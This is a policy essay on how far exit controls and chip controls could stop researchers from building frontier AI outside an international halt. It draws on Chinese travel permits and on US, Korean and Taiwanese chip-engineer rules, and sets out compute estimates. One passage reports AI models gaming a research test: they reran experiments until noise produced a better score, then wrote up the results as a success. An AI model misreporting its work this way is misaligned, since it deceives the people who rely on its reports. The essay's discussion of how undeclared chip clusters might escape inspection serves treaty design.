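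Two-thirds of the survey's respondents cared about the political climate of a country they might move to, and they probably cared about it at home too. Interviews by officials, especially foreign ones, could make that climate feel hostile. The Chinese researchers' experience suggests that many settled people will put up with suspicion for years as long as they can do their work. Only a few cases, such as Qian's, show what they do when they face suspicion and lose their work at the same time.

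Governments could influence immigration status more cheaply than any of these. In the 2019 survey, 69 per cent of respondents living in the US called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good AI research in the country. A regime could offer permanent residence to the foreign researchers it monitored and to their families, at a tiny fraction of the cost of paying each researcher $2 million a year. The offer would appeal most to researchers with children in American schools. It would also give recipients a reason to stay, because permanent residents can forfeit their status if they settle abroad.

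## Exit and employment controls on AI and chip specialists

Governments can also stop researchers from leaving. China has restricted the travel of some of its AI specialists since 2025, and the United States, South Korea and Taiwan have limited whom chip engineers may work for or where they may travel. All four governments want the research to continue at home and are trying to keep it from rivals.

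### Passports and travel permits in China

For years, Chinese institutions have held the passports of some academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies, as Nusca notes in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026). Controls on people at private AI companies are newer, and almost everything known about them comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

In March 2025, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model, some of its staff began handing in their passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports the official reason, which was that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. Staff sometimes heard that the restriction was company policy and sometimes that it was government guidance. The difference could matter to someone who wanted to leave, because an employee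 can escape a company policy by resigning.

At about the same time, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The officials feared that the entrepreneurs would give away technical secrets, that American companies would acquire valuable intellectual property, or that the US government would detain executives as bargaining chips. Entrepreneurs could presumably ignore this advice, at some risk to their relations with the government.

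The next reported step was compulsory official approval for travel abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (26 May 2026) described the requirement as applying to certain people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek whose advanced AI work the government considered strategically important. Some private-sector engineers had previously only had to report their trips, according to heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*. The list included founders and executives as well as researchers. It was unclear whether officials chose them by seniority, role or something else, so a mid-level engineer at Alibaba might not know whether the requirement applied until a trip came up.

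On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the permit requirement now extended to some families. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed permission even for short trips. Two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several specialists of the requirement, and officials reportedly planned to lengthen the list over time. In another summary, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, 정 (2026) adds that China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists.

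Family permits probably do more to prevent emigration than their small number suggests. An executive at a conference in Singapore whose children are in Hangzhou has a strong reason to fly home. The permits also affect people who know no secrets, such as a husband who wants a job abroad or a daughter with a place at a foreign university, so the policy may cause much more resentment than a control on the specialist alone.

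### Manus

The best-documented use of an exit ban against AI founders involved Manus, a start-up whose software agent carries out tasks such as coding and market research. Its founders started the business in Beijing. In mid-2025 they set up a holding company in the Cayman Islands and moved their headquarters and operating base to Singapore. Manus kept 40 core engineers, who also moved, and laid off the rest of its 120 employees, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university. The founders wanted to avoid American scrutiny of Chinese-linked companies and to sell the business for billions of dollars. Because they moved mainly to satisfy American investors, Manus is a poor example of Chinese travel controls driving people out.

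Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for a reported $2 billion, and in January China's commerce ministry began an investigation. By then Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, lived in Singapore and had moved much of their personal wealth there, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026). In March Chinese officials called both men to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026).

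On 27 April 2026 China's top planning agency issued a public one-line statement prohibiting the foreign acquisition of Manus and requiring the parties to withdraw. It gave no reasons, according to Chan, Leung and Chan's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta, the buyer, maintained that the deal had complied fully with the law. By September Manus was independent again under its original founders, TechNode reports in *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

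China could undo the sale even though the company, most of its staff and much of the founders' money were already abroad. The founders' return to Beijing must have made this easier. But Meta had already absorbed the team, and former Manus employees were still working at its Singapore office in April. Even after a reversal, Meta's engineers would keep anything they had learned from the Manus team. Other founders summoned to Beijing may also decide not to go.

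Chinese officials also tried to prevent similar moves. In March 2026 they warned the founders of AI companies against transferring talent, according to RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, and another start-up, MicoMind, distanced itself from American businesses after such warnings. China's new rules on investment abroad mention people working in other countries, cross-border technical guidance and training, according to Washinmura's *Following Manus Controversy, China Issues New Strict Regulations on Outbound Investment* (2026). A company that wanted to repeat what Manus did would probably have to consider those rules before moving its engineers, even if it moved no equipment.

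### The border rules of September 2026

China's published rules on leaving the country are narrower than the reported permits. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a regulation on 31 July 2026 that took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text with an English translation. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central authorities may forbid a citizen to leave for breaking export controls on goods or technology in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.

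The same article allows exit bans of between six months and three years for people who obtained travel documents by fraud or committed crimes abroad that harmed national security. Article 4 sets no time limit on bans for technology violations, so one could in principle last for the rest of an engineer's career.

Article 6 requires the authorities to tell the person in writing the facts and reasons for the ban and how to seek redress, unless notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A case involving frontier AI could easily fall under that exception, and the researcher might then learn of the ban only at the airport.

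Lawyers disagree somewhat about how far the technology clause reaches. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, argue that the regulation creates no new system of exit approval and that nobody may lose the right to leave merely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body, says in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) that the regulation provides a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Manus's chief executive, even where nobody has broken a specific export rule. Song and Guan's reading fits the wording better, since the clause requires a violation. The dispute may matter little in practice, because a law in force since 2013 already lets central authorities stop any citizen whose departure might endanger national security or interests.

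If Song and Guan are right, the regulation cannot be the basis for the permits that Bloomberg reported, because an Alibaba researcher who needs approval for a holiday in Thailand has not necessarily violated anything. News coverage has often confused the regulation with the permits. For example, Prior (2026) writes in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that the new rules specifically target people in batteries, rare earths and AI, but Article 4 names no industry.

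Who risks an exit ban depends on which technologies count as controlled. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. It could still restrict how researchers share unpublished knowledge. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether even a conversation might transfer controlled technology abroad. An engineer could explain a published training method to a foreign colleague but might break the rules by explaining why unpublished ones had failed. It is unclear how officials would prove what someone said in a private conversation abroad.

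Song and Guan also recommend that companies review departures in advance when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor. A cautious company might extend these reviews well beyond what the law requires, which would subject its employees to a control that no official had ordered.

China's internet regulator has tried to reassure the public that the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). But Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders would know how China used its wide powers only once there were cases, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports.

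### Predictions and the evidence so far

The most common prediction is that ambitious people will leave earlier. Both heise and Bloomberg expect this, and a columnist in Semafor's *What China’s biggest entrepreneurs don’t get* thinks at least some founders will go after seeing what happened to Xiao. The reasoning is sound, because officials restrict people they consider strategically important, and few students or junior engineers are. A talented 23-year-old who wants an international career therefore has a strong reason to leave before becoming important enough to need a permit. China would then lose some of its future leaders, even if it kept most of its current ones.

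No evidence yet shows that this is happening. The most useful figures on where AI researchers work come from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, which took place before the permits became known. Even the 2026 conference would be too early to show an effect, because authors normally submit their papers in May. Anyone who decided in September to do a doctorate abroad would probably not start until autumn 2027.

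Counts of departures would also show little this soon. If the September rules affected 1,000 specialists, and 2 per cent of them would emigrate in a normal year, about four would have left between mid-September and early December anyway. If the rules doubled that rate, about eight would have left, and the difference could be due to chance.

A second worry is that Chinese researchers abroad will hesitate to come home, because a job at a leading Chinese laboratory could cost them the freedom to leave again. China has been trying hard to attract scientists, with a new visa and generous research grants, according to The Straits Times. These offers lose some of their value if a researcher's family may later need permission to visit relatives abroad. Liu described a growing number of returnees in early June 2026, so the collection of passports at DeepSeek the year before evidently did not stop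 people from coming back. But Liu's report appeared only eight days after Bloomberg reported on the permits, and the returnees it described had made their decisions before then. Nobody has published evidence on whether the permits deter returnees.

Travel limits should also reduce collaboration. Chinese companies still publish papers and release models that anyone can download, so much of their knowledge crosses borders without travel. Li, the researcher quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, expects the loss to fall on the "tacit layer", the practical knowledge that people pass on by working together. This is plausible, but it is the hardest of the predicted effects to measure, and there is no evidence of its size yet.

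The visible responses so far look more like compliance than flight. The Next Web reports that several start-ups, including Moonshot AI, were considering moving their legal home back to mainland China. The New York Times' *Meta Deal Reversal Deepens Split Between China and Silicon Valley* describes start-ups raising money in China and building products for the domestic market. Fortune (2026) points out that founders who stay give up American funding and chips. This evidence covers companies, which have to file documents and explain themselves to investors. It may miss engineers who are applying for jobs abroad, because they have good reason to keep that secret.

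Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis whom Prior quotes, thinks restrictions on skilled people will eventually hurt China more than restrictions on money. Damien Ma of Carnegie China told a Singaporean newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, according to Nusca. They may well be right, but both were making forecasts. There was no visible exodus after a few months, which is too little time for China's case to prove whether exit controls drive researchers away.

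### The American rule on chip engineers

Limits on chip engineers have a longer record. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, as well as anybody inside the United States. Support included delivering or servicing equipment and helping others to do so, even if the equipment contained nothing American. An American engineer living in Shanghai and working for a Chinese company could therefore break American law by doing their job without a licence.

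Within days of the restriction, American toolmakers pulled staff out of Chinese factories, and ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for the machines that print chips, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. These companies could not risk offending the US government, and they could give their engineers other work. For employees like these, the restriction probably worked about as well as any government could hope.

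People who had built careers in Chinese companies had a harder choice. They could resign, hope for a licence or give up their American citizenship. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. The memory-chip maker YMTC asked American employees in core technical jobs to leave, according to the *Financial Times*. Gerald Yin, who had worked in Silicon Valley before founding the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, became a Chinese citizen again, his company disclosed in 2025. There seems to be no reliable count of how many people chose each option, so Yin's case shows only that some people will change nationality to keep their work.

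The option of renouncing citizenship weakens any rule that depends on it, including MIRI's plan to have the do-not-assist obligation apply to people wherever they go. A naturalised American with relatives and a job in a non-participating state could renounce and continue the work. Renunciation is a serious step, and wealthy people may owe a large tax on it, but that might not deter a founder who expects to build superintelligence. A regime could narrow the loophole by having every member state refuse entry to people who renounced in order to continue Banned Research, but this would not deter researchers who never needed to visit a member state again.

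### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea relies more on contracts. Under a 2022 law on strategic industries such as chips and batteries, the government can designate specialists at a company's request. The company may then sign agreements with them that restrict moves to foreign competitors. If it fears a leak, it can also ask the government for records of their trips abroad.

Such agreements can be slow to enforce. An engineer who had worked on advanced memory chips at the Korean company SK Hynix left in July 2022, having promised not to join a competitor for two years. He later became an executive at Micron, an American rival, and SK Hynix went to court. At the end of February 2024, a judge in Seoul barred him from working for Micron and set a penalty of 10 million won, about $7,500, for each day of violation. By then, less than five months of the two years remained. The order was based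 on an ordinary employment promise rather than the 2022 law, but a company enforcing a designated specialist's contract could face the same delay.

Since 2022, Taiwan has required people who work on its most important technologies with substantial government funding to get approval before visiting mainland China. The requirement lasts for three years after they leave the work, and violators can be fined up to NT$10 million (roughly $300,000). The rule generally would not apply to an engineer on a project without government money, or to one who met a Chinese recruiter in Tokyo. But passing protected technology to China is a separate crime, punishable by up to 12 years in prison.

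None of these three systems forbids people to emigrate. A Taiwanese engineer can move to Arizona and a Korean one to Munich if they respect their contracts and keep their former employers' secrets. This freedom probably makes the limits easier to accept, but it also leaves a determined person several ways to join a rival.

### Liang Mong-song

Liang Mong-song took such a route twice. He had studied at Berkeley under one of the inventors of the FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin that works better than flat designs at very small sizes. In 1992 he joined Taiwan's TSMC, where he became a senior research manager. He left in 2009 after a promotion went to someone else, then taught at a South Korean university with close links to Samsung. He formally joined Samsung in July 2011, a few months after his two-year non-compete period ended.

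TSMC sued him that autumn, alleging that he was giving its secrets to Samsung. The case reached Taiwan's highest court, which in 2015 upheld an order that barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. He had been there for four years by then. Samsung had already begun mass production of 14-nanometre FinFET chips, some months before TSMC produced its comparable generation, and had won part of Apple's next order for iPhone processors. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations of chip.)

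In October 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. About two years later the company started mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, and it has since made 7-nanometre ones for Huawei. In a leaked 2020 letter, Liang took credit for leading some 2,000 engineers through several generations of technology in three years, and threatened to resign, though he ultimately stayed.

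His record is probably the best modern evidence for the critics' view that one well-chosen person can help a rival a great deal. It needs some discounting because Samsung already had thousands of capable engineers and a research alliance with IBM, SMIC had state money and a large staff, and the FinFET had been public knowledge since the late 1990s. Both companies had strong reasons to pursue the same technology without him, and nobody can say how much later they would have developed it. The case also has the same selection problem as Qian Xuesen's.

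Liang's contract delayed his formal move to Samsung by two years, and the lawsuit did not keep him out of the company when it mattered. A ban on working for one named company did not stop him from later joining another in a third country. Taiwan has since made its laws much stricter, partly because of cases like his, but a scientist in his position today could still resign and teach abroad while waiting to join a competitor.

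### When the government also bans the work

All these controls are meant to protect a lead. An engineer at DeepSeek who cannot travel freely can still train frontier models, for good pay and among talented colleagues, and China wants that work to continue. A halt would take the work away as well, so even if China's permits caused hardly any emigration, researchers might still leave under a halt.

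Employers would also have less reason to help enforce controls during a halt. TSMC and SK Hynix took legal action against former employees, the American toolmakers withdrew their own engineers, and DeepSeek collected passports. Companies do this partly because they fear the government and partly because a departing specialist may strengthen a competitor. An AI company that had closed its frontier team would have less to protect and might be glad to stop paying the salaries. It might still guard its secrets if it expected the halt to end. Otherwise the state would have to monitor these specialists without help from the managers who know which of them matter.

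Limits of two or three years would be far too short to protect a halt, though they suit a race, in which knowledge soon goes out of date, as Qian's did. During a halt, the limits would have to last about as long as the halt itself, and people who accept two years on full pay may not accept twenty.

In some ways a regime would have an easier task. China has to worry that strict controls will discourage students from entering AI, whereas a government that wanted a halt would welcome this. Competition between states also creates many of the offers that controls have to overcome. Semafor's columnist suggests that the United States could give more visas to Chinese founders, and Samsung and SMIC both gained from hiring a man whom TSMC wanted to keep. If the United States, China and South Korea all banned the same research, none of them could lawfully offer frontier jobs to the others' specialists.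 The controls would then need to stop only moves to secret projects or to states outside the regime, a much smaller task than preventing every move to a competitor.

China would bring an existing exit-permit system into such a coalition, and its officials presumably already know the names of many people whom a control regime would track. But the same system could help China cheat, because a whistleblower who needs permission to leave with a spouse and children could not easily take the asylum promised in the MIRI draft. The other members would have good reason to insist on a way for whistleblowers and their families to leave before accepting exit permits as a contribution to the treaty.

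## What departed researchers could build outside the regime

Some researchers would leave under any of these controls. What they could build would depend on who joined them and whether they could get the chips, data and money needed for a frontier model.

### People

People would probably be the easiest to find. David Luan gave his estimate of fewer than 150 people in an August 2025 interview with The Verge, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*. He added that another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a team that already included enough of the 150. Both figures are rough, since Luan gave them offhand and was an Amazon executive competing to hire these people.

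A handful of emigrants might be enough to start with. According to Luan, frontier projects become less efficient as they grow because every decision about training affects every other, and he would rather have ten of the best people than a hundred average ones. He also said some of the best had entered the field only three or four years earlier. But newcomers learn fastest beside colleagues who remember what went wrong in previous training runs, and Luan would start a new laboratory with a tiny team and lots of compute. Without chips, emigrants could teach new colleagues only by describing past training runs.

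DeepSeek is the best evidence that a group trained mostly at home can get close to the frontier. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, often for no more than a year. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that he hired mostly recent graduates and doctoral students.

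A country with as many good engineers as China could therefore do without emigrants. A small country could not staff a company like DeepSeek from its own universities, so experienced researchers from abroad would add much more there. But a small country is also less likely to have the hardware. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 AI chips before the United States restricted their sale to China. Liang Mong-song, too, joined chipmakers that already had large staffs and plenty of money.

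DeepSeek also had the advantage of following others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, notes that several laboratories built reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one. Some used several times less training compute. Epoch AI doubts that such copying is enough to catch up while the leaders keep advancing. A halt would stop the leaders, so an outside project could catch up with the last lawful models, but it would have to make any further discoveries itself.

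### How many chips a banned model takes

The MIRI draft's limits on training, 10^22 operations for a run that needs approval and 10^24 for one that is illegal, depend on a third limit, on hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was standard in AI data centres a few years ago, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues work out what somebody could do with 16 undeclared ones. At half its capacity, in the 8-bit arithmetic that some developers use for training, an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second:

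10^22 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

A small group could pass the lower limit in about a week without anyone noticing. An illegal run of 10^24 operations would take a hundred times as long, tying up all the group's chips for two years.

The table extends this calculation to larger clusters and to 10^26 operations. xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model known to have passed that level, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The last column gives the drafters' view of how hard a cluster of roughly each size would be to find.

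| H100 chips | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably feasible |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Easy |

Real projects would be slower, so the times in the table may need multiplying by about three. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for roughly eight weeks on 2,048 chips with about the same arithmetic speed as H100s. Scher and colleagues estimate that the run took 3 × 10^24 operations, which those chips would complete in 17 days at half capacity.

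Even so, the regime is weakest against clusters of around 1,000 chips. The chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price, and it is unclear whether inspectors could find them. A few dozen emigrants who smuggled in that many could exceed the legal limit in five or six weeks. This might not be a disaster, because the drafters set the limit below the level at which they expect models built with mid-2025 methods to be dangerous. A run of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 chips about a year at DeepSeek's rate, and intelligence services could probably locate a cluster that big. In a non-participating state, though, they would have to attack the cluster or persuade the government to close it.

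Emigrants could also build on existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 operations to train, and anyone could download many of them. The draft therefore sets a stricter limit, 10^23 operations, on further training of models that existed before the agreement. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in 73 days, which makes this by far the easiest prohibition to break in secret. Memory would be an obstacle. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, while a trillion-parameter model such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 takes up about 1,000 gigabytes in an 8-bit format before any training begins, and ordinary training needs several times as much. A group with so few chips would have to work on smaller models or adjust only a small part of a large one.

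### Who controls the supply of chips

To get more chips, an outside project would have to buy from very few companies. American firms, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, and TSMC makes nearly all the processors in a couple of plants in Taiwan. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on the processors. The high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies were in the coalition, no outside country could make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

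To cut off this supply, the United States and China would also need Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Because Taiwan's status makes an ordinary signature awkward, Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without being a party to the non-proliferation treaty. China's membership matters because its companies are trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain. If China stayed outside the agreement and succeeded, it could supply itself and other non-participating states.

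Control over new chips would not affect chips already installed. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has been building some of the largest AI data centres outside the United States and China. If a country with 100,000 modern chips refused to join, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a few weeks. Its chips would fail or become obsolete over several years, but that might be too late. MIRI therefore says it is vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, and expects them to be persuaded because they depend on American or Chinese trade.

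A country without such a stock would be in a similar position to Egypt in the 1960s, when German engineers could build rockets but could not get the electronics to guide them. Renting computing power would not help much either, because inspectors would monitor the use of members' data centres, including by customers abroad.

### Data and money

Emigrants would lose access to most of their former employers' data. Luan said that text from the web was running out and was of little use for training agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. Agents learn from simulated workplaces and records of people doing long, reliable sequences of work. Amazon can get these from its own clinics, warehouses and shops, whereas a new laboratory abroad would depend on what local companies or ministries could offer. The laboratory could fill some of the gap by having downloaded models generate examples,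 so the shortage would probably slow its work without stopping it.

Money would be a problem mainly because of chips. Luan's own start-up, Adept, had raised $450 million and was among the first to work on agents. He and most of its technical team left for Amazon in 2024, and he said a major reason was that he expected compute and talent to keep getting more expensive. He thought each of the main research problems left on the way to general intelligence would need a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. Luan had a reason to make this sound inevitable, since he was explaining why he had given up his company's independence. Still, Adept had skilled people, legal status and more money than most illegal projects could raise, and its leaders decided they could not stay at the frontier alone.

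Catching up with the leading AI developers costs far less than being one of them. DeepSeek valued the chip time for V3's final training at $5.6 million, although this left out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the hardware. A rich government could pay tens of billions if it had to, but under an effective coalition nobody could legally sell it the chips.

### Doing more with fewer chips

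Researchers who could not get chips would have every reason to work on needing fewer, and this is the best reply to MIRI's confidence in controlling hardware. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency that the MIRI draft assumes is an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024). Sixteen H100s perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, so to match a model that now takes 10^26, training would have to become 200 times as efficient. At the historical rate, this would take:

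log 200 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.8 years

The estimate covers progress up to 2023, and the field may have sped up since. If efficiency now improved at twice the old pace, the gain would be ninefold a year and the wait about two and a half years. But thousands of researchers with enormous clusters produced these gains, and a halt would stop most of that work. If an outside project progressed at a tenth of the old pace, its yearly gain would be about 12 per cent and the wait would be 48 years. Reasoning like this supports MIRI's view that a state with little compute would need many years, although a single invention as good as the transformer could shorten the wait considerably.

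Emigrants could keep up more of the old pace if good efficiency research can be done without large experiments, and some of it can. In one public contest, 36 people cut the time to train a small language model on eight H100s from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half between May 2024 and March 2026. They needed only patience and a modest budget. Developers later used one of the contest's methods, an optimiser called Muon, to train much larger models, including Kimi K2.

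However, Moonshot had to modify Muon before it worked reliably in a model thousands of times larger than the contest's, and a group with 16 chips could not have tested the modification at full size. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found in 2025 that most of the historical efficiency gain came from changes that help mainly in large training runs, and that small models had improved far more slowly. A group short of chips would therefore have trouble both making the most valuable discoveries and benefiting from them.

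A halt would nevertheless give the outside project an advantage that followers normally lack. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better efficiency lets more people train a model of a given ability, but also raises what the developers with the most compute can achieve. Leaders therefore tend to stay ahead in ordinary competition. During a halt they would stop advancing, and every improvement abroad would narrow the gap. If the regime instead ran an official frontier project, that project could also use published improvements and would probably keep its lead.

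The draft allows for falling requirements by letting the head of the coalition's technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would last 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it. Lower limits would make it harder to hide a project in a member state, but they would not bind a country that had never joined.

### Whether AI could replace the missing researchers

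A project that attracted only a few experts might use AI to do the work of those it lacked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether AI can make a discovery in AI research. Epoch AI told Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. It compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes.

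GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote up the results in a way that implied success. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did better but fell short of the human method, even though their training data probably included the human paper. The test covered a single discovery, so AI might do better on other problems. It took 3,000 chip-hours, or about eight days on 16 chips, so emigrants could repeat it many times, and one success might be enough.

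AI is more useful when it has a clear target or an expert to direct it. In tests by the company Prime Intellect, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were much better than other models at reducing the number of steps needed to train a small language model, though none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people using Fable 5 to speed up a training script needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

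The largest gains so far have been inside a frontier company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis of the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

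Anthropic also has a great deal of compute, which emigrants would lack. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half once one allows for the extra chips that the company probably gave its researchers. His argument uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

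The two exponents add up to one, so each person's output depends on their compute. A researcher with a hundredth of their former compute would produce 0.01^0.45, or about 13 per cent, of their former output. With a thousandth, they would produce 4.5 per cent. The earlier model of departures assumed that emigrants would keep a tenth of their output, which by this formula would take about 1/170 of their former compute. The formula may overstate output at such low levels, because an experiment that does not fit on the available chips produces nothing.

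Under the same formula, AI that multiplied the team's labour by five would multiply its output by about 2.4. But AI needs chips to run on, so a group with few chips would have to choose between using AI workers and testing their ideas. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rough remark by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies run their own systems with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary customers do. Companies in the regime could also refuse to serve the emigrants, who would then depend on models they had downloaded before the halt.

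Whether automation makes each departure matter more or less depends on what AI still cannot do. If AI could do everything a leading researcher does, a government with enough chips would not need emigrants, and controls on researchers would achieve little. If AI did most of the work but still needed expert direction, 20 experienced people with 10,000 chips might replace a staff of hundreds. Owen and Bye's results fit the second case better, since somebody had to notice that the reported improvements were mostly noise. A person who has trained large models is much more likely to notice this than a local graduate.

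AI can make an expert much more productive but cannot yet replace one. That could change quickly. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If a halt began now, the outside world would be left with today's AI. If it began after AI could replace experts, the copies of that AI already in circulation, and the chips to run them, would be a greater danger than the people who left.

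### When a few emigrants would be dangerous

Suppose the same 20 researchers could settle in either of two countries. The first has 160 H100s and cannot buy more. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 20 years there with the chips at half capacity, so the researchers would spend their careers on small models unless they found a far more efficient method. The second country has 100,000 chips and several hundred competent engineers who have never trained a frontier model. Those chips could complete the same run in about six weeks if they worked at the rate DeepSeek achieved, and the researchers might save the local team a year or more of failed attempts.

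The danger from the second country would depend on how far today's models are from superintelligence, which nobody knows. If the gap were small, that country might close it within a year or two, and the emigrants could speed this up enough to matter. If closing the gap took 10^28 operations, the same 100,000 chips would need about ten years at DeepSeek's rate. The coalition would then have time to negotiate, impose sanctions or sabotage the project, and the chips would be wearing out in the meantime. The emigrants would also matter much less in a country with enough experts of its own, such as China, because it could continue without them.

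A long halt would give emigrants time to finish a slow project and train successors. But their hardware would wear down over that time, and more of the emigrants would be ready to retire or go home.

All of this assumes that powerful AI will still need large numbers of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a different approach to AI might need far fewer, and that their agreement would fail if that approach worked. A few researchers could then be dangerous even in a country with almost no AI hardware, or in a private house in California.
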